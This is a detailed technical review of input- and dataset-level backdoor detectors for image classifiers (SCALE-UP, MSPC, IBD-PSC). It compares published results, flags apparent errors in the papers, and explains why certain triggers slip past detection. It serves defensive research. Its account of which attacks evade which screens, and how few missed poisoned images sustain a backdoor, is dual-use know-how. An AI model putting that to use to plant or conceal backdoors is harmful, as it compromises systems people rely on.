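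The code may also have differed. Hou and colleagues write in their main text that they ran every rival detector from its official code, but their appendix gives a widely used third-party toolbox as the source for SCALE-UP. They also allow the defender 100 benign images in total. If the same limit applied to their SCALE-UP rerun, the class correction had about ten images per class on CIFAR-10, a tenth of what Guo and colleagues used. Pal and colleagues changed the warp so that poisoning would succeed without control of the training process. Guo and colleagues published instructions for reproducing their WaNet scores, so running that code on a ResNet-18 would be an easy way to rule out some of these explanations.

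Results differ again on larger images. Pal and colleagues measured 0.991 for WaNet on Tiny ImageNet, well above the original 0.943. Hou and colleagues measured only 0.563 for WaNet on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, but their table lists the same AUROC (0.563) and F1 (0.356) for STRIP against WaNet on that dataset. A copying error seems more likely than two unrelated detectors matching to three decimals on both measures by coincidence.

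Results for other detectors also vary widely between research groups. *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 of 0.025 for TeCo, another input screen, against the Adaptive-Patch attack on CIFAR-10. Hou and colleagues had obtained 0.948 for the same detector, attack and dataset. The two groups used different networks and may have set different thresholds, but a gap this large is a reason not to rely on any single rerun, including an unfavourable one for SCALE-UP.

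### Attacks and datasets outside the original comparison

Guo and colleagues use Blend as an example to explain how triggers work, but it is not among their six attacks. Both reruns included it, and SCALE-UP performed badly against it in both, apparently because amplification can wash out the faint overlay. Pal and colleagues measured 0.503 on CIFAR-10, 0.712 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.632 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Hou and colleagues measured 0.644 on CIFAR-10, 0.579 on GTSRB and 0.531 on their ImageNet subset. Unlike the WaNet result, this weakness appeared in every set-up that either group tried.

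Altogether, Hou and colleagues ran SCALE-UP against thirteen attacks on CIFAR-10, and the scores fall into two groups with little in between. Seven are above 0.94. They include BATT, at 0.959, although brightening an image does nothing to strengthen a rotation. IAD, which uses a second network to generate a different trigger for each image, scores 0.967, and Adaptive-Patch 0.941. Five attacks score below 0.7. Besides Blend and WaNet, these are:

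- NARCISSUS, which poisons only images of the target class (0.673)
- TaCT, whose trigger works only on images from a chosen class (0.614)
- SRA, which replaces a small part of a finished network with malicious parameters (0.580)

The remaining attack, BPP, which reduces the number of colour levels in an image, scores 0.860.

The TaCT result is surprising because Guo and colleagues also tested a trigger that worked only on images from one class in the original paper. The data-free version scored 0.971 on CIFAR-10, the same as for ordinary BadNets. The way the attacker enforces the restriction may explain the difference. TaCT adds triggered images from the other classes to the training set with their correct labels. Mo and colleagues call this "laundry" and explain that it stops the network from learning an overwhelmingly strong signal for the trigger. SCALE-UP needs such a signal, since Guo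 and colleagues assume that the network overfits its poisoned images.

Some scores are far below 0.5, which means the poisoned images were usually less stable than the benign ones. In the rerun by Pal and colleagues, this happened with Adaptive-Blend at a poisoning rate of 0.3% (0.331) and with DFST (0.352), an attack that restyles the whole picture to look like a sunrise. Flagging the least stable images would do better than chance against these attacks, but the defender doesn't know which attack to expect, and the reversed rule would miss most BadNets images.

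SCALE-UP is also unreliable on road signs. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail on GTSRB and on handwritten digits. They suspect that networks overfit the benign images in such simple datasets, which makes benign predictions stable too. In Hou and colleagues' tests on GTSRB, SCALE-UP scored 0.913 against BadNets and 0.902 against BATT, but only 0.762 against PhysicalBA, 0.733 against ISSBA and 0.309 against WaNet. It can also do poorly on large photographs, scoring 0.322 against IAD on the ImageNet subset even though it detected IAD easily on CIFAR-10.

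The averages printed by Hou and colleagues understate how well SCALE-UP did in their own tests. Its printed average AUROC on CIFAR-10 is 0.731, but the seven scores in that row average 0.874. The copy on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference submissions, has the same printed average for CIFAR-10. The printed averages are also too low for GTSRB (0.700 instead of 0.726) and the ImageNet subset (0.725 instead of 0.747). On CIFAR-10 the errors change the ranking. TeCo beats SCALE-UP by the printed averages, 0.858 to 0.731, but the individual scores put SCALE-UP slightly ahead, 0.874 to 0.867.

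### False alarms

Hou and colleagues also measured false positive rates on CIFAR-10 for eight of the attacks. In the network with a BadNets backdoor, SCALE-UP flagged 73% of benign images from the target class and 29% of other benign images. Across the eight attacks, the rates ranged from 54% to 94% for the target class and from 19% to 29% for other classes. If all ten classes are equally common, SCALE-UP rejects between 23% and 33% of all benign images.

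These rates are hard to reconcile with the F1 of 0.913 that Hou and colleagues report for SCALE-UP on BadNets. With equal numbers of poisoned and benign images, a detector that flags a third of the benign ones has an F1 of at most 0.86, even if it catches every poisoned image. The two results must therefore come from different thresholds or different mixtures of images. A defender who chose the threshold more carefully could probably get a false positive rate below 33%.

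Pal and colleagues used a fixed threshold of 0.5. On CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP flagged 18% to 19% of benign images whatever the attack, while the share of poisoned images it caught ranged from 4% for Adaptive-Blend to 94% for the label-consistent attack. With Blend, it caught 13% of poisoned images and flagged 18% of benign ones, so a flagged image was less likely to be poisoned than an unflagged one. The false positive rate was 4% to 7% on Tiny ImageNet and about 15% on the ImageNet subset.

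How serious this is depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a service receives 10,000 images, of which 10 carry a BadNets trigger, and the screen performs as it did for Pal and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with a true positive rate of 0.569 and a false positive rate of 0.189. The expected numbers are:

$$10\times 0.569\approx 6 \text{ poisoned images caught},\qquad 9{,}990\times 0.189\approx 1{,}890 \text{ benign images flagged}.$$

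Only about one flagged image in 330 is then poisoned. If the service withholds every flagged prediction, it rejects nearly a fifth of its legitimate requests and still lets four attacks through. If it sends the flagged images to a person instead, that person must check almost 1,900 images to find six poisoned ones, and some triggers are invisible.

If the true positive rate stayed the same, the false positive rate would have to fall from 18.9% to about 0.06% for half of the flagged images to be real attacks. SCALE-UP's false positive rate on Tiny ImageNet was lower, but still far too high. It caught 95.5% of BadNets images and flagged 6.7% of benign ones, which in the same example means nine or ten attacks caught and about 670 false alarms.

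The six caught images are also an average over three training runs. The true positive rate of 0.569 has a standard deviation of 0.296, so the screen would catch about nine of the ten attacks if the network were one standard deviation better than average, and about three if it were one worse. The defender could not tell which kind of network they had without images that carry the trigger.

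## What individual failures show, and a repair that masks the image

SCALE-UP works well against some attacks and hardly at all against others, and the reason isn't clear from average scores. Pal and colleagues looked at individual failures in CIFAR-10 and their 200-class subset of ImageNet, both poisoned images that changed label when amplified and benign images that kept theirs. Most of these failures involve clipping, which turns pixels white when they exceed the maximum value. Hou and colleagues also blamed clipping, and avoided it by amplifying the network's parameters, which have no maximum. Pal and colleagues kept amplifying pixels, but darkened and masked the image first.

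The table uses invented pixel values to show the main kinds of failure. Each row follows two shades that the network may need to tell apart.

| Image | Shades compared | Original | ×3 | ×7 | ×11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, patterned patch | Dark and light parts of the patch | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.6, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Poisoned, white patch | Grey background and patch | 0.25, 1 | 0.75, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
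| Poisoned, Blend overlay | Grey pixel under black and white parts of the overlay | 0.24, 0.44 | 0.72, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Benign, dark bird | Bird and sky | 0.03, 0.7 | 0.09, 1 | 0.21, 1 | 0.33, 1 |
| Benign, white digit | Black background and digit | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Benign, pale aeroplane | Aeroplane and sky | 0.6, 0.8 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

### Poisoned images that lose their trigger

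By the time the multiplier reaches 7, the patterned patch has become a plain white square, which the network may no longer recognise. The white patch stays the same, but its surroundings turn white and hide it. In both cases the backdoor stops working, so the label changes and the poisoned image gets a low score.

Amplification damages Blend's trigger most because the overlay is faint. Pal and colleagues mixed 80% of each image with 20% of a random pattern, and in one of their CIFAR-10 examples the pattern has practically vanished at a multiplier of 7. If $x$ is the original pixel value and $t$ the pattern's value, both on a scale from 0 to 1, the amplified pixel is $7(0.8x+0.2t)$ before clipping. Once $x$ reaches about 0.18, or 46 on the scale from 0 to 255, this is at least 1 for every possible $t$, so clipping removes all trace of the overlay. That fits the near-chance AUROC they measured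 for scaled prediction consistency (SPC) against Blend.

If clipping causes these failures, a trigger made only of black and white pixels should survive better than a coloured one. The CIFAR-10 results of Pal and colleagues agree with this. SPC caught 94% of the poisoned images in their label-consistent attack, which used a 3×3 square with values of 0 or 255, but 57% in their BadNets attack, which used a 5×5 colour patch. The comparison is loose, since the two attacks also poison different images. How often clipping destroys a trigger also depends heavily on the dataset. On the larger pictures of Tiny ImageNet and the ImageNet subset, SPC caught more than 95% of BadNets images, even though the trigger was again a colour patch.

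### Benign images that keep their label

The dark bird in the table stays darker than the sky at every multiplier, so its outline survives and the network can still recognise it. Pal and colleagues also found many benign images whose dark main object kept its structure. Hou and colleagues point to pixels that are already black or white, which amplification cannot change.

Less often, amplification turns an image completely white and the prediction happens to stay the same. In one CIFAR-10 case, the network still predicted "aeroplane" after the aeroplane had disappeared. This may help explain the many false alarms that Hou and colleagues measured on benign images of their target class, which was also "aeroplane". If their networks labelled blank white images "aeroplane", some of these false alarms would have happened without a backdoor. Poisoned images would also have stayed in the target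 class after losing their triggers, making the test look better than it was. Hou and colleagues tried all ten target classes with their own detector, but report SCALE-UP's results for only one.

Pal and colleagues also describe a picture of a cat in which high multipliers erased the cat but left a yellow patch, and the network kept predicting "cat". To test whether the patch was responsible, they pasted it onto other backgrounds. The network predicted "cat" when the background was black or faint random noise, but not when it was another photograph. The patch was therefore enough to produce the label only when nothing else in the picture competed with it, as happens when amplification erases everything else.

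The cat is the only case in which the researchers tested the explanation by changing the image. They chose all the pictures because the test had failed on them, so the pictures do not show how common each failure is. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) likewise argue in *PSBD* that benign and backdoor features can each survive or disappear under scaling. Two of them also worked on the paper by Pal and colleagues, so their argument is not independent support.

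### Digits and road signs

Guo and colleagues suspected that overfitting causes SCALE-UP's failures on MNIST and GTSRB, but gave no scores for either dataset. Another possible explanation for the MNIST failure is that the images show white strokes on a black background, so amplification leaves most of each image unchanged and mainly brightens the grey edges of the strokes.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, report figures for MNIST, but only for training sets in which one class is larger than each of the other nine. They planted a BadNets backdoor that targets the largest class. If that class has $\rho$ times as many images as each of the others, it makes up $\rho/(\rho+9)$ of the set before poisoning. The table compares this share with SCALE-UP's results.

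| Size ratio $\rho$ | Target class's share of images | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 98.9% | 17.5% |
| 10 | 53% | 100% | 56.8% |
| 100 | 92% | 100% | 84.3% |
| 200 | 96% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

In the first three rows, the false positive rate is close to the target class's share of the images, as it would be if SCALE-UP flagged nearly every benign image of that class and few others. The target class was also the largest, so either the backdoor or the class's size could have made its images stable. At a ratio of 200, SCALE-UP flags almost nothing. Two detectors that work on different principles also drop to almost zero at that ratio, so the cause may be the set-up rather than the test.

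With the mildest imbalance, SCALE-UP caught nearly every poisoned digit and raised about as many false alarms as Pal and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. The test therefore does not always fail on MNIST, and Guo and colleagues said only that it fails in some cases.

The evidence that overfitting plays a part is better for road signs. Hou and colleagues ran their detector, which amplifies parameters, on networks without a backdoor. It flagged 6% to 7% of benign images on GTSRB and 2% to 3% on CIFAR-10. Clipping cannot explain this difference because the detector doesn't change the pixels, and Hou and colleagues also blame overfitting.

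### How MSPC scores an image

Pal and colleagues call their repair mask-aware SPC, or MSPC. It cleans a training set and does not screen live inputs. The defender trains a network on a received set of images that may be poisoned, then uses that network to find the poisoned ones. Someone who buys a finished network without its training data cannot use the method in this way. The defender needs no images known to be clean and does not have to choose a threshold.

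MSPC first subtracts a small number $\tau$ from every pixel value. It then multiplies each pixel by the corresponding value of a mask $m$, which lies between 0 and 1:

$$x^m=(x-\tau)\odot m.$$

The method amplifies this altered image by each multiplier in the set $S$ and compares the new labels with the label of the original image. A matching label counts as +1 and a different label as −1, and the score is the average:

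$$\mathrm{MSPC}(x)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n\in S}\phi_n(x),\qquad
\phi_n(x)=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } C(\mathrm{clip}(n\cdot x^m))=C(x)\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Pal and colleagues use $\tau=0.1$ and the eleven multipliers from 2 to 12. An image that keeps its label in ten copies scores $(10-1)/11\approx 0.82$, while one that keeps it in three scores $(3-8)/11\approx -0.45$.

The subtraction delays clipping. It changes the values of the patterned patch in the first table from 0.2 and 0.6 to 0.1 and 0.5. At a multiplier of 7, these become 0.7 and 1, so the pattern is still visible. At 11, both become white. The subtraction also turns every value up to 0.1 black, which removes detail from the darkest parts of the image.

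A mask value of 0 removes a pixel, so a mask that covers the bird but exposes the trigger removes what kept the benign image's label stable. A small value above 0 dims the pixel instead. With a mask value of 0.1, the patterned patch has values of 0.11 and 0.55 at a multiplier of 11, so its pattern survives. When Pal and colleagues draw their masks, they mark pixels whose mask values exceed 0.08, or only 0.001 for WaNet, which suggests that many of the useful mask values are small.

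### Finding the mask without knowing the trigger

Fitting the mask requires some poisoned images, but the defender needs the mask to find them. Pal and colleagues treat this as two linked optimisation problems. They give each training image $x_i$ a weight $w_i$, which is 1 if they currently consider it poisoned and 0 if they consider it benign. The first problem chooses the weights:

$$\min_{w\in\{0,1\}^N}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-w_i)\,\mathrm{MSPC}(x_i).$$

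The second chooses the mask, using only the images whose weight is 1:

$$\min_{m}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n\in S}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(F(x_i)\,\|\,F(n\cdot x_i^m)\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1.$$

$F$ gives the network's probability for each class. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is 0 when they are identical. It replaces the label comparison because labels change abruptly and so provide no useful gradient for improving the mask. The last term penalises large masks, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

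In practice, the method alternates between the two problems:

1. Set every value of the mask to 1.
2. Compute the MSPC score of every training image.
3. Mark images with positive scores as poisoned and the rest as benign.
4. Adjust the mask so that the network gives the marked images similar probabilities before and after masking and amplification.
5. Return to step 2 with the new mask.

Pal and colleagues repeat this for four rounds. The mask depends on the weights, but they hold it fixed while choosing the weights, which they describe as a compromise that makes the problem manageable.

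The first problem makes zero the threshold. Setting an image's weight to 1 removes its score from the sum, so the method minimizes the sum by removing every positive score and keeping every negative one. With eleven multipliers, no score can be exactly zero.

Pal and colleagues chose the threshold for the defender when they decided to count a match as +1 and a mismatch as −1. If $s$ is the share of copies that keep their label, the score equals $2s-1$, so a positive score means that more than half of the copies kept their label. This is the same rule as a threshold of 0.5 on an ordinary SPC score. If a mismatch counted as −2, the method would flag an image only when more than two thirds of its copies matched. The choice should be judged by how well it works across datasets.

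With a mask of 1 everywhere, the score differs from SPC only by the subtraction, so the first round can start from a very poor guess. Against Blend on CIFAR-10, SPC flagged a smaller share of the poisoned images than of the benign ones. If the subtraction made no difference, the mask's first training group would contain about 635 of the 5,000 poisoned images and 8,235 of the 45,000 benign ones. MSPC still ends up catching 99.9% of the poisoned images.

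One possible reason is that all the images share a single mask, which can suit every poisoned image because they have a pattern in common. Benign photographs of different objects have much less in common. The subtraction may also improve the first guess. The exact size of the subtraction seems to matter little, because the AUROC stayed above 0.9 for most values of $\tau$ that Pal and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10.

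In their pictures, the mask concentrates on the trigger when the trigger is a patch. For Blend and WaNet, which alter the whole image, they suggest the mask finds the "effective part" of the trigger. But Hou and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.986 for MSPC against BATT, whose trigger is a rotation and so has no location in the image. A mask can evidently help separate backdoored images from clean ones without isolating a trigger.

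### Detection results

The table gives Pal and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10. They poisoned 10% of the training set for every attack except Adaptive-Blend, for which they poisoned 0.3%. The Trojan attack uses a patch computed from the last layer of a network.

| Attack | SPC, AUROC | MSPC, AUROC | MSPC, true positive rate | MSPC, false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.832 | 0.951 | 100% | 15.6% |
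| Blend | 0.503 | 0.953 | 99.9% | 10.4% |
| Label-consistent | 0.925 | 0.954 | 99.6% | 14.3% |
| TUAP | 0.813 | 0.928 | 99.0% | 15.1% |
| Trojan | 0.769 | 0.955 | 100% | 10.2% |
| WaNet | 0.726 | 0.933 | 87.9% | 11.3% |
| DFST | 0.352 | 0.575 | – | – |
| Adaptive-Blend | 0.331 | 0.905 | 90.4% | 12.0% |
| Average | 0.656 | 0.894 | | |

MSPC outperforms SPC against every attack, especially Blend and Adaptive-Blend, which use faint overlays that clipping can erase. Its results are good except on DFST, where its AUROC is only 0.575 and varies greatly between training runs (standard deviation 0.175). Pal and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible limitation.

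The older detector STRIP has a lower average than MSPC, at 0.846, but beats it on six of the eight attacks. MSPC's average is higher because of Adaptive-Blend, where STRIP scores 0.138. Without that attack, STRIP averages 0.947 and MSPC 0.893. However, STRIP needs clean images, while MSPC is meant to work without them.

On CIFAR-10, MSPC's false positive rates are between 10% and 16%, so a defender who discards every flagged image loses many benign ones. With BadNets, MSPC finds all 5,000 poisoned images but also flags about 7,000 benign ones. On Tiny ImageNet and the ImageNet subset, its false positive rate is below 1%, compared with 4% to 16% for SPC. MSPC also outperformed SPC on a vision transformer with a BadNets backdoor, scoring at least 0.98 on all three datasets, while SPC scored between 0.90 and 0.92.

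Results vary more when the attacker poisons fewer images. At a poisoning rate of 5%, MSPC detected 83% of Blend images and 86% of TUAP images, with standard deviations of 18 and 14 percentage points.

Hou and colleagues reran MSPC and found similar false positive rates, between 13% and 19%. MSPC detected every BadNets image and 99% of BATT images, but only 55% of WaNet images in the test that used WaNet's extra random warps.

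Lin and colleagues found that MSPC did much worse on CIFAR-10 training sets with unequal classes. When one class was twice as large as each of the others, MSPC caught 88% of BadNets images but also flagged 45% of benign ones. When one class was a hundred times as large, it caught only 23% of BadNets images. Lin and colleagues argue that a very large class distorts any detector that relies on patterns across the whole dataset. MSPC seems especially vulnerable because stable benign images from the large class could fill the group it uses to fit the mask. Both reruns come from researchers with a rival detector, but real collections often have unequal classes, and MSPC's own tests used balanced ones.

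### What the missed images can still do

Pal and colleagues also removed the images that MSPC flagged and trained new networks on the rest. For BadNets, this cut the average attack success rate from about 100% to 0.5% or less on all three datasets. But on CIFAR-10, accuracy on benign images fell from 88.4% to 81.4%, probably because so many benign images were removed too.

With Blend on the ImageNet subset, by contrast, MSPC found 93.5% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged only 0.3% of the benign ones. But after cleaning and retraining, the attack still succeeded on 89% of triggered images, down from 99.6%.

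The original training set was 10% poisoned. Missing 6.5% of the poisoned images leaves 0.65% of the original set, and the benign images that remain amount to 89.73% of it. The poisoning rate of the cleaned set is therefore

$$\frac{0.10\times 0.065}{0.10\times 0.065+0.90\times 0.997}=\frac{0.0065}{0.9038}\approx 0.72\%.$$

Cleaning reduced the poisoning rate by a factor of about 14, but the attack success rate fell by only ten percentage points. In a set of 100,000 images, 650 poisoned ones would remain, a rate far below the 7% that Feng and colleagues reported for Blend.

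On Tiny ImageNet, MSPC found 97.9% of Blend images, which left a poisoning rate of about 0.23%. The attack still succeeded 32% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. A backdoor can survive a very high detection rate because a network may need very few examples to learn the trigger.

The averages can also hide a complete failure. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate after retraining averaged 32.9% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 46.6 percentage points. These figures are consistent with two runs near 0% and one near 99%. The detection rate for WaNet, 87.9% with a standard deviation of 17 points, is likewise consistent with two runs in which MSPC found every poisoned image and one in which it found about 64%. A defender who cleaned the data once could have got either a harmless network or one in which the backdoor worked almost every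 time.

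## Amplifying the network's parameters instead of the pixels

A prediction also depends on the network's parameters, which, unlike pixels, have no maximum value, so Hou and colleagues amplified those instead. Gu and colleagues had already strengthened a backdoor in 2017 by scaling up a few parameters, but they knew which neurons responded to the trigger. A defender does not know this, so Hou's group amplified batch normalisation layers, which are found throughout most convolutional networks. They named the detector IBD-PSC, for input-level backdoor detection via parameter-oriented scaling consistency.

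### What batch normalisation does

Each layer of a convolutional network produces a set of grids of numbers, called feature maps, and each map records where a certain pattern occurs in the image. The numbers in one map may be much larger than those in another. A batch normalisation layer puts every map on a common scale by subtracting its mean $\mu$ and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma$. It then applies two parameters that the network learned in training, $\gamma$ and $\beta$:

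$$b=\gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta.$$

Here $a$ is an input to the layer, $b$ is the corresponding output, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The parameter $\gamma$ scales the values, and $\beta$ shifts them.

Suppose $a=7$, $\mu=5$, $\sigma=2$, $\gamma=0.8$ and $\beta=0.1$. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the layer's output is $0.8\times 1+0.1=0.9$. Multiplying $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by 1.5 gives $1.2\times 1+0.15=1.35$, which is 1.5 times 0.9. Amplifying both parameters therefore scales the layer's whole output by the same factor.

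The next normalisation layer does not cancel this increase, because in use it relies on running averages of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ saved from training, as *On the Pitfalls of Batch Normalization for End-to-End Video Learning* (2022) explains. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are computed from the current batch of images. Recomputing them from the amplified input would scale the numbers back down, but the saved averages let the increase through. Ten increases of 1.5 times in a row would compound to a factor of $1.5^{10}\approx 58$. The real figure differs because the layers also subtract fixed means and some signals skip layers through shortcuts, but Hou and colleagues did find that the final features grew as they amplified more layers.

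### The effect in backdoored networks

They first tried this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, which has 20 batch normalisation layers. They tested three networks with backdoors (BadNets, WaNet and BATT) and one clean network. They multiplied $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by 1.5 in the last of these layers, then in the last two, and so on towards the front. For each version, they averaged the confidence in the original label over 2,000 test images.

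In the backdoored networks, confidence fell for benign images and barely changed for poisoned ones. In the clean network, it fell for both at almost the same rate. Guo and colleagues had seen the same pattern with brighter pixels, and when used as a control, the clean network has the same weakness here as in their experiment. The paper also gives a theorem that, under assumptions about how the features are distributed, enough amplification pushes any image into the target class.

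### The steps of IBD-PSC

The defender needs the whole network and about 100 benign images with known labels. The first three steps prepare the detector, and the rest apply to each incoming image:

1. Copy the network and multiply $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by 1.5 in its last batch normalisation layer.
2. Classify the benign images with this copy. If it gets 60% or fewer wrong, amplify one more layer, moving towards the front, and test again. Let $k$ be the number of amplified layers when the error first exceeds 60%.
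3. Build five amplified networks, with the last $k$, $k+1$, $k+2$, $k+3$ and $k+4$ layers amplified.
4. Classify the incoming image with the original network and note the label $y'$.
5. Record the confidence that each of the five amplified networks gives to $y'$.
6. Average the five confidences.
7. Flag the image if the average exceeds 0.9.

The average in step 6 is the parameter-oriented scaling consistency, or PSC. With $n$ amplified networks, it is

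$$\mathrm{PSC}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=k}^{k+n-1}\hat F_i(x)_{y'},$$

where $\hat F_i(x)_{y'}$ is the confidence in $y'$ from the network with its last $i$ layers amplified.

Step 2 is used to find the point at which ordinary recognition fails, because the backdoor may still work there. With 100 images, the measured error is only accurate to within about five percentage points, so $k$ could easily be one layer too high or too low. Averaging over five networks reduces the effect of such a mistake. The algorithm doesn't specify what to do if a network's error never passes 60%, or passes it so close to the front that fewer than four more layers remain to amplify.

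Hou and colleagues report that the search stopped at $k=10$ on one of their backdoored networks. The table shows invented confidences for such a network, using the benign ship and poisoned frog from the earlier example, with "lorry" as the target class.

| Image | Original label | 10 layers | 11 layers | 12 layers | 13 layers | 14 layers | PSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign ship | ship | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
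| Poisoned frog | lorry | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The defender accepts the ship and flags the frog. The threshold of 0.9 is strict, because a poisoned image whose confidence is 1 in four networks and 0.45 in the fifth would score 0.89 and be accepted.

### A misprint in the formula

The formula printed in the paper starts the sum at $i=1$ instead of $i=k$, but still divides by $n$. With $k=10$, this adds up fourteen confidences and divides by five. Suppose the ship's confidence falls gradually from 0.99 to 0.60 as the first nine layers are amplified, and that those nine values add up to 7.92. Its score is then

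$$\frac{7.92+0.85}{5}\approx 1.75,$$

which is impossible for an average confidence and nearly twice the threshold. A detector built this way would flag almost every image.

Dividing by fourteen would give a true average, but it would include nine networks that hardly disturb benign images. The ship would score 0.63 and the frog, if those nine networks were certain of "lorry", would score 0.99. The gap between them would shrink from 0.79 to 0.36. The paper's description of the five networks shows that the sum should start at $k$, so the error is only in the formula, but a programmer who worked from the formula alone would build a useless detector.

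### Results on standard attacks

Hou and colleagues used the same settings against all thirteen attacks. The table compares their results on CIFAR-10 with those of TeCo, which had the best average AUROC of the three rival detectors.

| Attack | TeCo, AUROC | IBD-PSC, AUROC | IBD-PSC, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.967 |
| Blend | 0.675 | 0.998 | 0.960 |
| PhysicalBA | 0.748 | 0.972 | 0.942 |
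| IAD | 0.909 | 0.983 | 0.952 |
| WaNet | 0.923 | 0.984 | 0.956 |
| ISSBA | 0.901 | 1.000 | 0.986 |
| BATT | 0.914 | 0.999 | 0.966 |
| Label-consistent | 0.818 | 0.980 | 0.834 |
| TaCT | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
| SRA | 0.933 | 0.976 | 0.943 |
| BPP | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| NARCISSUS | 0.927 | 0.939 | 0.924 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 0.947 | 0.999 | 0.961 |
| Average | 0.899 | 0.985 | 0.949 |

IBD-PSC scores above 0.93 on every attack, including the five on which SCALE-UP scored below 0.7. The researchers ran seven of the attacks on GTSRB and the 200-class subset of ImageNet, where IBD-PSC averages 0.969 and 0.990 respectively.

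The Blend result fits the explanation that clipping caused SCALE-UP's failure, since amplifying parameters leaves the faint overlay intact. The result does not prove that explanation, because IBD-PSC also differs from SCALE-UP in using confidence instead of label counts and in having access to the whole network.

The choice of target class has little effect on detection. When the researchers tried each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as the target of BadNets, IAD and WaNet, the average AUROC stayed above 0.96 for each attack. They also tested two other convolutional networks, PreActResNet-18 and MobileNet, against four attacks, and the AUROC ranged from 0.937 to 0.989.

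*TED++* (2025), which proposes a rival detector, counts IBD-PSC among the most effective defences. Lin and colleagues tested it against ten attacks in their study of training sets with unequal classes, and reported three sets of results. In the best set, IBD-PSC caught 91% of poisoned images on average and flagged 10% of benign ones. In the worst, it caught 43% and flagged 24%. Even in the best set, it caught 69% of images from an attack called Sleeper Agent, and flagged a quarter of benign images when tested against NARCISSUS. Lin and colleagues also have their own detector to promote, but the figures show that near-perfect detection depends on conditions like those of the original tests. It also depends on the attack. *Checkerboard* (2026), which introduces a newer one, reports that IBD-PSC caught 2.7% of that attack's poisoned images on CIFAR-10.

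### False alarms

A buyer who screens inputs because a network might have a backdoor will often have a clean network. Hou and colleagues trained five clean networks for each dataset. On these networks, IBD-PSC flagged 0.3% to 0.4% of benign images from the ImageNet subset, compared with 2% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and 6% to 7% on GTSRB.

For 10,000 benign photographs like those in the ImageNet subset, this means about 30 to 40 false alarms. If ten triggered images also arrived and the screen caught them all, roughly one flagged image in four would be a real attack. With SCALE-UP on CIFAR-10, it was one in 330. The one-in-four estimate assumes that a backdoored network raises no more false alarms than a clean one, which often isn't true on CIFAR-10.

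The next table gives the share of benign CIFAR-10 images that IBD-PSC flagged in backdoored networks. The last column combines the other two, assuming all ten classes are equally common.

| Attack | Target class | Other classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.2% | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| PhysicalBA | 4.1% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| ISSBA | 17.2% | 0.6% | 2.3% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 4.3% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
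| Blend | 18.3% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| BATT | 0.9% | 6.9% | 6.3% |
| SRA | 0.5% | 10.1% | 9.2% |
| WaNet | 69.2% | 8.2% | 14.3% |

Most of these rates are much lower than SCALE-UP's, but with WaNet the screen rejects about seven in ten genuine pictures of the target class. Hou and colleagues write that their method works whether or not a benign image comes from the target class, and support this with plots for four attacks, but their own WaNet result contradicts it. If the screen had the same fault on a backdoored road-sign classifier, it would reject most real examples of the sign the attacker chose.

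Such a lopsided pattern could at least help the defender. A set of 100 benign images contains about ten from each CIFAR-10 class. If the screen flagged seven of the ten aeroplanes and almost nothing else, the defender would have an obvious reason to suspect the aeroplane class.

In most of these networks, amplification lowers confidence for benign images of the target class. The researchers looked at 30 such images for several attacks and found that the lost confidence moved mainly to one other class, usually one that is difficult for the network, such as "cat". They did not expect this and left the explanation to future work.

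As with SCALE-UP, the published false positive rates and F1 scores do not always fit together. For WaNet, an overall rate of 14.3% limits F1 to 0.93 when poisoned and benign images are equally common, yet the paper reports 0.956. In another test, with only 0.5% of the training images poisoned, the paper reports a WaNet true positive rate of 79.1%, a false positive rate of 86.4% and an AUROC of 0.936. A detector with those two rates cannot have an AUROC above

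$$0.864\times 0.791+0.136\times 1\approx 0.82.$$

A false positive rate of 8.64% would fit the AUROC, so the decimal point may be in the wrong place.

### Cleaning a training set

IBD-PSC can also find poisoned images in a training set, which is what MSPC was designed to do. Hou and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 against the BadNets, WaNet and BATT attacks, and it found every poisoned image. In the same test, MSPC found only 55% of the images poisoned by WaNet. After the researchers removed the images that IBD-PSC flagged and trained new networks on the rest, the attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time.

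The screen again removed benign images. It discarded 7,985 to 9,119 of the 50,000 training images, although only 5,000 were poisoned. Accuracy fell from 93–95% in the original networks to 86–89% in the new ones.

### Which parts of the method matter

The simplest version would amplify the parameters of a single layer by a large factor. Hou and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 and counted how many benign images the network then assigned to the target class. The test works only if amplification changes the predicted class of benign images.

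| Layer amplified | Factor | BadNets | WaNet | BATT | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5 | 96.8% | 10.5% | 62.9% | 0.0% |
| 1st | 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.2% |
| 15th | 5 | 11.4% | 99.3% | 99.1% | 76.8% |
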